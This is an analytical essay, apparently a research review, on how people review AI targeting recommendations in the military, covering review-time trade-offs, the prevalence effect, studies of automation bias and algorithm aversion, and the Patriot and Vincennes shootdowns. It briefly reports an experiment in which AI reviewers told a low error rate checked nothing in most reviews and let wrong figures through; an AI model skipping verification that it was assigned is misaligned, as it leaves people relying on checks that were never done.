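Even checking a random selection of recommendations works better than spreading review time evenly across all of them, mainly because reviewers have fewer chances to reject good advice. Choosing well helps much more, but it requires some sign of risk, such as a low confidence score or a friendly patrol nearby, and it misses errors that look safe.

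The unit could also hold back the 540 recommendations it has no time to check, of which about 513 are correct and 27 are wrong. Holding them all back is better than approving them all if a wrong approval is more than 19 times as bad as losing a good recommendation. Many people would say a strike that kills civilians is that bad. Naito proposes a limit of this kind for patent offices and courts, where the number of submissions can grow faster than the number of reviewers.

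Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out which drafts a reviewer should check when others are waiting. She should check a draft only if its apparent risk is above a threshold, which rises as her time becomes scarcer. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows. Reviewers who respond sensibly to the queue therefore let more risky drafts through unchecked when such drafts are more common. If checking falls during a busy period, the reviewers may have too much to review, so a commander should not assume that they have become complacent.

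All these rules require reviewers to know roughly how often the software is wrong. In Lijo's calculations, overestimating the AI's accuracy does more harm than underestimating it, because the errors that get through when checks are skipped do much more damage than the time wasted on unnecessary checks. If a reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, the loss can be nearly five times as large as if she believes they are ten times more common.

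Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers checking figures in AI-written financial briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30 per cent, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so the result may not apply to people.

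The unit would have to check many recommendations to show that the software is accurate enough to go unchecked. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1.4 per cent, the unit would need about 220 carefully checked recommendations in a row with no errors. They would have to involve the same kind of target and conditions, and the result could become out of date if the enemy changed tactics.

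The formula for *t*\* also assumes that every second of delay does the same harm, which is wrong for the air-defence operator. Waiting does little harm until the 48 seconds run out, and then she could lose the base. If she has only one aircraft to check, she should spend nearly all of that time checking it. With the illustrative numbers, that gives her a 46 per cent chance of catching a wrong label.

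### Errors that more time may not catch

However long a check lasts, reviewers catch at most a share *D* of the errors, and *D* can fall, partly because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first studied it in visual search in 2005. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared ordinary breast screening with a laboratory session, and found that clinicians missed cancers at 1 per cent prevalence that they found at 50 per cent.

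*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Someone reviewing the output of very accurate software might likewise notice an odd detail and decide it is probably nothing. This problem affects people who do check, so it is separate from checking less often after a run of successes.

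The pooled estimate may overstate the effect in military review. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but people who review targets may not find out for weeks, if ever.

The evidence is mixed on whether more time helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having them search in pairs solved the problem of missed rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), by Fleck and Mitroff, found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. *Errors in visual search* suggests a way to reconcile these results. Misses were almost random when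 targets were clearly visible, so more time and attention could help, but people tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second look might therefore catch a wrong grid reference but not a faint sign that a vehicle is an ambulance.

The prevalence effect alone probably does not cancel the benefit of more accurate software. Halving the error rate would bring no gain if the catch rate fell by 30 per cent, from 77 to 54 per cent. In the 2005 experiment, it fell by only about a quarter, from 93 to 70 per cent, even though targets became fifty times rarer.

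For extremely rare targets, the effect may be much larger. Players of a search game found 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the items appeared at exactly those cut-off rates, 10,000 searches would contain 100 of the more common item or 15 of the rarer one. Players would miss 8 of the more common item and 11 of the rarer one, so the rarer item would get through more often. However, these were different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.

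The other reason is that a reviewer who sees only the data the software saw cannot find a mistake in that data. If a database lists a building as a barracks five years after it became a school, the software recommends it as a target and the reviewer finds the same entry when she checks. More time doesn't help her, because everything on the screen agrees.

Suppose half of the software's errors come from data that the reviewer also relies on, so *D* cannot be higher than 0.5. At 60 recommendations an hour, the unit would approve about 1.7 errors an hour instead of 0.7, and it would still approve 1.5 even with unlimited time to review. A photograph taken that morning or a call to someone who knows the street could reveal more of these errors than another hour spent reviewing the same data.

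Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically modeled a person working with an automated alarm as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. They found that the alarm setting that is best for the machine alone is not best for the machine and the person together, and that designers could improve results a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. For a targeting unit, this could mean that slightly less sensitive software gives better results, because it makes fewer recommendations and reviewers have longer for each one.

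More reviewers do not necessarily solve either problem. Reviewers who all read the same database all make the same mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses but left the prevalence effect in place. Pooling did not help where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases, because majority voting then increases the miss rate. For example, if three people each independently miss 60 per cent of errors, a majority vote misses 65 per cent.

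### Which numbers researchers have measured

A unit can count its reviewers and recommendations, and it can estimate the software's error rate by thoroughly checking a sample of recommendations against better data than the software had. How serious each of the two kinds of error is remains a judgement about lives and military value, which an experiment cannot settle.

Researchers have measured *d* in several settings, mostly medical. Physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about one kind of harmless calcium deposit, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. In the life-support simulation,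 *d* was 57 per cent. The share varies a lot with the kind of error, so a single value of *d* for a whole targeting system would hide the kinds of error that reviewers rarely catch.

Much less is known about how *d* changes with time. Naito cites research on patent examiners. When promotion left them fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. This is evidence for the direction of the curve but not its shape. Lijo measured a curve, but for AI reviewers, which caught 32 per cent of planted errors after one look at the source data, 48 per cent after three and all of them after nine. The experiment with pathologists is a reason for caution, because the countdown did not make them follow the AI to the wrong side of the threshold more often. There seems to be no published curve for people who check military targets.

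This gap matters because the case for deferring depends on *k*. If *k* were 10 seconds instead of 60, a 12-second check would catch 45 per cent of errors instead of 10 per cent. Reviewing all 600 recommendations would then leave about 28 errors an hour, counting both kinds, compared with 38 when *k* is 60 seconds and 30 when everything is approved unchecked.

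## Do soldiers and officers accept wrong advice from AI?

Soldiers and officers sometimes accept wrong advice from AI, but in the few experiments on them they did so less often than many critics of military AI expected. Some experiments found signs of too little reliance. Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a strike based on a human's information than on a machine's, and Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore the machine. However, these experiments mostly tested how people respond to a single piece of advice, and reliance on a machine can go wrong in other ways.

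### How often cadets followed wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.

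In the test, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft from an image that obscured some of its features. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was wrong about half the time regardless of how the adviser was described.

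Kahn and colleagues then looked at the five easier rounds, in which the image showed enough for participants to work out the answer themselves. In 3.9 per cent of trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. Civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

These percentages understate the risk because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was correct. A second analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and background in AI. It gave rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The adjustment explains little of the increase, since leaving out the trials with correct advice would by itself double the rates.

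| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher rates are more useful for judging how well a human check works, because they describe what people do when the machine is wrong. But they leave out cases where a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer. She had nothing to change, so she was not counted as following wrong advice. In air defence, an operator who had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile one would fire on it, and would be more confident because the AI had given the same answer.

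It is not clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason, since it teaches every cadet to work with AI and most cadets expect to use such systems in their careers. But they did not test the training's effect, and they say they cannot establish the cause. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people became much more used to AI in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology.

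The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing, and so had good reason to listen to advice. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five aircraft and so are a crude measure of skill. The odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 0.4 times those for a civilian, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

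Cadets may not be typical of the armed forces. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and none had yet served as an officer. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Do soldiers reject good advice?

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, which they define as failing to follow correct AI advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI from the start, so the study's apparent finding that soldiers are much more likely to trust AI too little than too much may not hold.

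Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials is too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved advice from an AI, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is

$$236 \times 5 \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

That is almost the same as the 516 trials in the analysis. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to the 1,592 analyzed. Both totals therefore appear to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. A cadet who answered "friendly", saw the AI recommend "friendly" and kept her answer would count as averse to the AI because she did not switch.

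By a rough estimate, aversion falls from 44 per cent of all trials to about 6 per cent if it excludes cases where the cadets already agreed with the AI. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, and 229 trials counted as aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258. In the other 59 or so, they switched to the correct answer about 29 times and kept their own wrong answer about 30 times.

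The true figure may be higher, because the time limit and the obscured features probably made first answers worse than they would be in practice. Still, the study is poor evidence that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The same rough numbers suggest that the cadets used advice quite well. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about a tenth of the time if it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong because the image contained the answer.

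Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to their abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The sample size, realistic interface and participants' military experience make it the most relevant of these studies to targeting.

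*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

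In these experiments, aversion means trusting the AI less than a human, not less than its accuracy justifies. If personnel approved 90 per cent of a human analyst's wrong recommendations and 85 per cent of a machine's, they would count as averse to the machine despite approving most of its wrong recommendations. Comparing the two sources therefore cannot show whether people trust either of them too much. Researchers would also need to know how often participants approved the right strikes and rejected the wrong ones.

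It could also be sensible to become more wary of the AI when more civilians are at risk. Let *q* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If a reviewer has nothing else to go on, approving it is the better choice only if

$$q\,C_A < (1-q)\,C_R$$

where *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>R</sub> are, as before, the costs of a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. Suppose a reviewer believes that the human analyst is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the AI 10 per cent. She should approve the analyst's recommendations as long as a wrong strike is less than 19 times as bad as a missed one, but the AI's only if it is less than 9 times as bad. If it is 5 times as bad, she should approve both. If it is 12 times as bad, because more civilians live nearby, she should approve only the analyst's. A reviewer who weighed the costs carefully would therefore show aversion only when the stakes were high. Whether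 she was wrong to do so would depend on whether the AI really made more mistakes.

The effect of the added information is encouraging because it suggests that participants objected partly to the lack of reasons, not just to the machine. According to the abstract, explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But details can either help a reviewer notice that a target is wrong or make a wrong target look convincing, and equal approval rates for humans and machines are consistent with either effect.

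The Australian trainees did not seem to defer to the AI or to resist it. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 of them to play a gunner who uses a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. The rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software, and others had none.

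Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision. In one series of clips, trainees did far worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. If Dobos and colleagues used a standard logit model, their estimates for the clearer footage imply that trainees were right about 93 per cent of the time when he carried a rifle and 29 per cent when he carried a camera, which means they usually shot him when he had the camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of those mistakes, but there was no sign that they did.

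Dobos and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some trainees may have ignored the labels because they had been told the labels could be wrong. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. That preference would offer little protection to an analyst reviewing a building listed in a database, because she cannot see it directly. The labels also named objects rather than telling anyone to shoot. In the simulated ground battle by Rovira and colleagues, wrong information of this kind did not lower accuracy either, but wrong recommendations did.

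The Australian study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the clearer footage in the other series of clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, where zero means no effect. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.2. By comparison, the estimate for the camera was −1.72.

### What makes people trust or follow AI

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about how much the person had heard of AI and about programming and using AI products. They estimated how often people changed their answer after seeing an AI's advice.

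| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, those with some rely on it too much, and those with the most know when to question it.

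The curve supports only part of this account. It counts every change of answer, including changes to a correct one, so it measures how much people followed the AI, not how often they were wrong to do so. The peak was close to the average score, so "a little knowledge" was about what a typical participant had. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. The study also compared different people at one time rather than following anyone as they learned more, so it cannot show that a short course on AI would make an officer more gullible.

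West Point cadets scored higher on background in AI than the matched civilians (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). This could put them past the peak, which might explain why they followed wrong advice less often. But Kahn and colleagues found that background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. They tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

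Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The description hardly affected the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would make sense in the field, where a tested system is usually better than an untested one. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often, so the description made cadets more willing to follow advice that was no better. Similarly, officers who know that their software passed its tests could keep trusting it after an enemy has found a way to deceive it.

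Senior officers also make distinctions between systems. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the AI's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. This method, called a conjoint survey, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

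On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. Officers trusted AI that collected intelligence (0.68) or protected forces (0.66) more than AI used for strikes. They also trusted AI more if it was not fully autonomous and if international rules governed it. Lushenko concludes that service members do not defer uncritically to machines, contrary to what some scholars have claimed.

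The survey shows that officers judge AI by its merits when they read how precise the system was and how many civilians had died. An operator who has just received a label from an AI system doesn't know whether it is wrong or what will happen if she acts on it, so she could share these officers' opinions and still accept a wrong label.

Stated trust also predicted behaviour poorly in the West Point study. Cadets scored slightly higher than the matched civilians on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. The score also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice. The groups did differ in the expected direction on one question, which asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. This fits Lee and See's view that questions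 about trust need to be specific.

### Low trust and lost awareness

Shereshevsky argues that fears of automation bias go beyond the evidence. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will approve an AI's targets almost automatically, but few have tested this on soldiers and many overlook research on algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky warns that they have repeated the assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. Shereshevsky also says that the Israeli research is a single study with clear limits, and wants researchers to find out when people rely on AI too much and when too little.

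These findings are good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to AI. The cadets usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, and the Israeli personnel were harder to persuade with an AI's information than with a human's. But automation bias can be dangerous even if it is not universal. Even an 8 per cent chance of following wrong advice could lead to many deaths if the advice were about whom to attack. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report that Kahn co-wrote, describes the bias as a significant challenge for military operations and says it has already harmed users and bystanders.

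None of these studies measured situational awareness, so the argument also leaves open whether relying on AI reduces it. Participants made conscious decisions about an aircraft, a stranger or a proposed strike presented to them. Nobody had to notice a target that the AI had missed, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omission errors. A soldier who is suspicious of every alert might still assume that nothing is there when the AI raises no alert.

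The tests were also short. Cadets judged ten aircraft, and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips. Neither group spent months with a machine that is right 99 times in 100, so the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe had little chance to develop. At West Point, the advice was wrong so often that an attentive cadet could see she needed to check it. In the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, people who experienced one early failure checked more carefully for the rest of the session. Soldiers who use an accurate system every day may therefore become less careful than these participants were. But experienced soldiers might also learn where the system tends to fail, which a short test doesn't allow.

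A person can distrust a machine and still lose awareness because of it. If the air-defence operator doubts the software but gets all her information from its display, she can't tell which labels are wrong. Suppose she rejects 10 per cent of labels out of general suspicion. If 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, she will on average reject 1 of them and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so she will accept 9 of the machine's errors and add 99 of her own. Rejecting labels at random like this reduces total errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

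Distrust helps if it makes her look for other evidence, such as the radio message about the electrical fault, but she may not have time or another source. Even if she has both, she can investigate only what she knows about. An officer who rejects half of an AI's proposed strikes has thought carefully about the sites on its list but may know nothing about the sites it left out.

People can also stop paying attention to a system without changing their opinion of it. A supervisor can sincerely say that she does not trust an automated monitor, then spend the next 20 minutes answering the radio without once looking at the monitor. A survey would record her low trust, and she might reject a single wrong recommendation in an experiment, but neither result would show that she had stopped watching.

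Shereshevsky thinks the scale and speed of AI targeting are a more serious danger than automation bias. In one hypothetical example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the analysts' targets and only 60 per cent of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes based on the analysts' work and nearly 11,000 based on the AI's. Officers' reluctance to accept individual AI recommendations would therefore do little to limit the destruction.

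Shereshevsky's concern here is about lawful strikes and is based on theory, not an experiment. With that many targets, officers would also have far less time to check each one. In the Israeli experiments, personnel judged AI recommendations more favourably when they had more detail to consider, but officers with a long queue of targets might not have time to read that detail.

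## What do the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show?

The soldiers in the experiments were not in danger, but accident inquiries describe crews who believed they were under attack and were using systems they had trained on. In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported incoming missiles. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's system held accurate data about the aircraft. Both systems followed programmed rules, whereas much of today's AI learns patterns from data. But much like people using AI in such operations, the crews had to decide within minutes whether the information on their screens was right.

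### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its role in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply.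 They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The evidence for a missile was weaker than it looked, even though everything the crew could see pointed to one. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq. The criteria also included the lack of a transponder reply, so when the crew queried the transponder and got no reply, they learned little that the computer's classification hadn't already taken into account.

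The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a Mode 1 query would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew had almost no other source of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They were in much the same position as the air-defence operator would be if she had not heard the radio message about the electrical fault.

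Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

The American explanation was narrower. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, along with the training and the battery's isolation. The operators gave the computer's classification more weight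 than it deserved, but because the Army had taught them to do so, it is hard to describe the shootdown as automation bias in the individual operators.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but they put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

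On 2 April, Patriot displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare to fire, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

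Central Command's summary gives a somewhat different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. The two accounts disagree about whether the operators were tracking the aircraft or a false signal, and whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

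In either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery had a 1 in 100 chance of making such a mistake, and their mistakes were independent, both would make it only once in 10,000 times. But if the same aircraft or interference misled both, the second report added almost no evidence.

If Hawley's account is right, the director also lacked awareness of the machine. The director could have known the position of every aircraft in the area and still not realized that "ready" now meant "fire". The standby arrangement was meant to give people a second look, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

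### Supervisors without the training to supervise

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) gave the Army an explanation that applied beyond the two crews: automation had turned air-defence operators into supervisors of a computer, and the Army had not trained them for this different job, in which people easily lose awareness and skill. The paper is mainly a guide to earlier research, not an investigation of the shootdowns, but it draws on the Army's boards of inquiry and first-hand observation of Patriot training.

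In their view, an air-defence crew needs to know the facts and rules of air defence, judge what a situation calls for, and work the controls. The Army taught the facts in classrooms and the controls in simulators, but spent little time on the judgement that connects them. The boards of inquiry had likewise criticised training that emphasised "rote drills". Practice in firing whenever a missile symbol appears does not teach a crew to notice that the symbol might be wrong.

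Working conditions made supervision harder still. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley traces that mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more air traffic could be mistaken for a missile. Yet after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

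Hawley wrote the first version of the 2005 paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, which makes the diagnosis more credible than most explanations of accidents. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Still, the published version also includes findings from 2003. Hawley accepts that researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when, and a warning that errors of some kind will eventually happen is hard to prove wrong.

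In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the US military buys software. Contractors typically hear from operators only when a system is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. This fits the Defense Science Board's finding that the encrypted transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises without anyone properly fixing it. Hawley makes the same complaint about development, so the two explanations are compatible. Better training could have taught crews to doubt a missing reply, but could not have repaired the transponder or narrowed the computer's criteria.

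The Army fixed only some of these problems, according to Hawley's 2017 account. It accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight to decisions to fire, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

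The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the most drastic change. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

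### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and automates tasks such as classifying targets and matching them with weapons. The crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

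The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft was climbing. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, which would make the shootdown an example of algorithm aversion.

Aegis had data from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner, but the inquiry's findings do not support the stronger claim that the screen showed "airliner" and the crew chose to ignore it. The aircraft's rising altitude fit an airliner that had just taken off better than an attacking fighter, but someone still had to draw that conclusion. The inquiry also found that the aircraft was transmitting a civilian transponder code, while a crew member reported a military one. Military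 aircraft can transmit civilian codes too, so the code was evidence of an airliner, but not proof.

It is also unclear why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Ding discusses three explanations:

| Explanation | What a crew member would have seen | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The crew expected an attack | The airliner's rising altitude | They unconsciously ignored or misread evidence that did not fit |
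| Someone confused two numbers | The airliner's falling distance from the ship | They read distance as altitude |
| Aegis changed the airliner's track number | The altitude of a US Navy aircraft that was landing | They read correct data about the wrong aircraft |

The Navy and Congress favoured the first explanation, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. Later research by Captain Kristen Dotterway challenged it and put more weight on information overload and confusing displays. Dotterway also reconstructed how the track number may have changed. USS Sides was tracking the same airliner under a different number. Aegis may have combined the two tracks under the number from Sides, then given the old number to a US aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Aegis did not alert operators to the change, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about the US aircraft,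 which really was descending.

The display also made the crew's mistake easier to make. It showed altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. A single reading of 9,000 feet could come from a climbing airliner or a diving fighter. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator. His managers replied that the display had little space, that operators might get too much information, that the width of the radar beam could distort the calculation, and that the Navy had not asked for one. Jaffe told Ding that some of these objections were reasonable.

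### Opposite failures, and the awareness missing from both

In the usual comparison, the Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong, and the Vincennes crew misread or overrode one that was right. If so, general advice about trust is of little use, because crews need a way to tell whether the machine is right in a given case. Telling crews to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to believe the altitude data.

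The contrast is weaker if Dotterway's reconstruction is right. In that account, a crew member on the Vincennes believed what the system displayed, but an automated change that nobody had noticed made the display misleading. The shootdown would then resemble the Patriot cases more than algorithm aversion. The inquiry's finding that the data were accurate would still be true, because every altitude was correct for the aircraft it belonged to.

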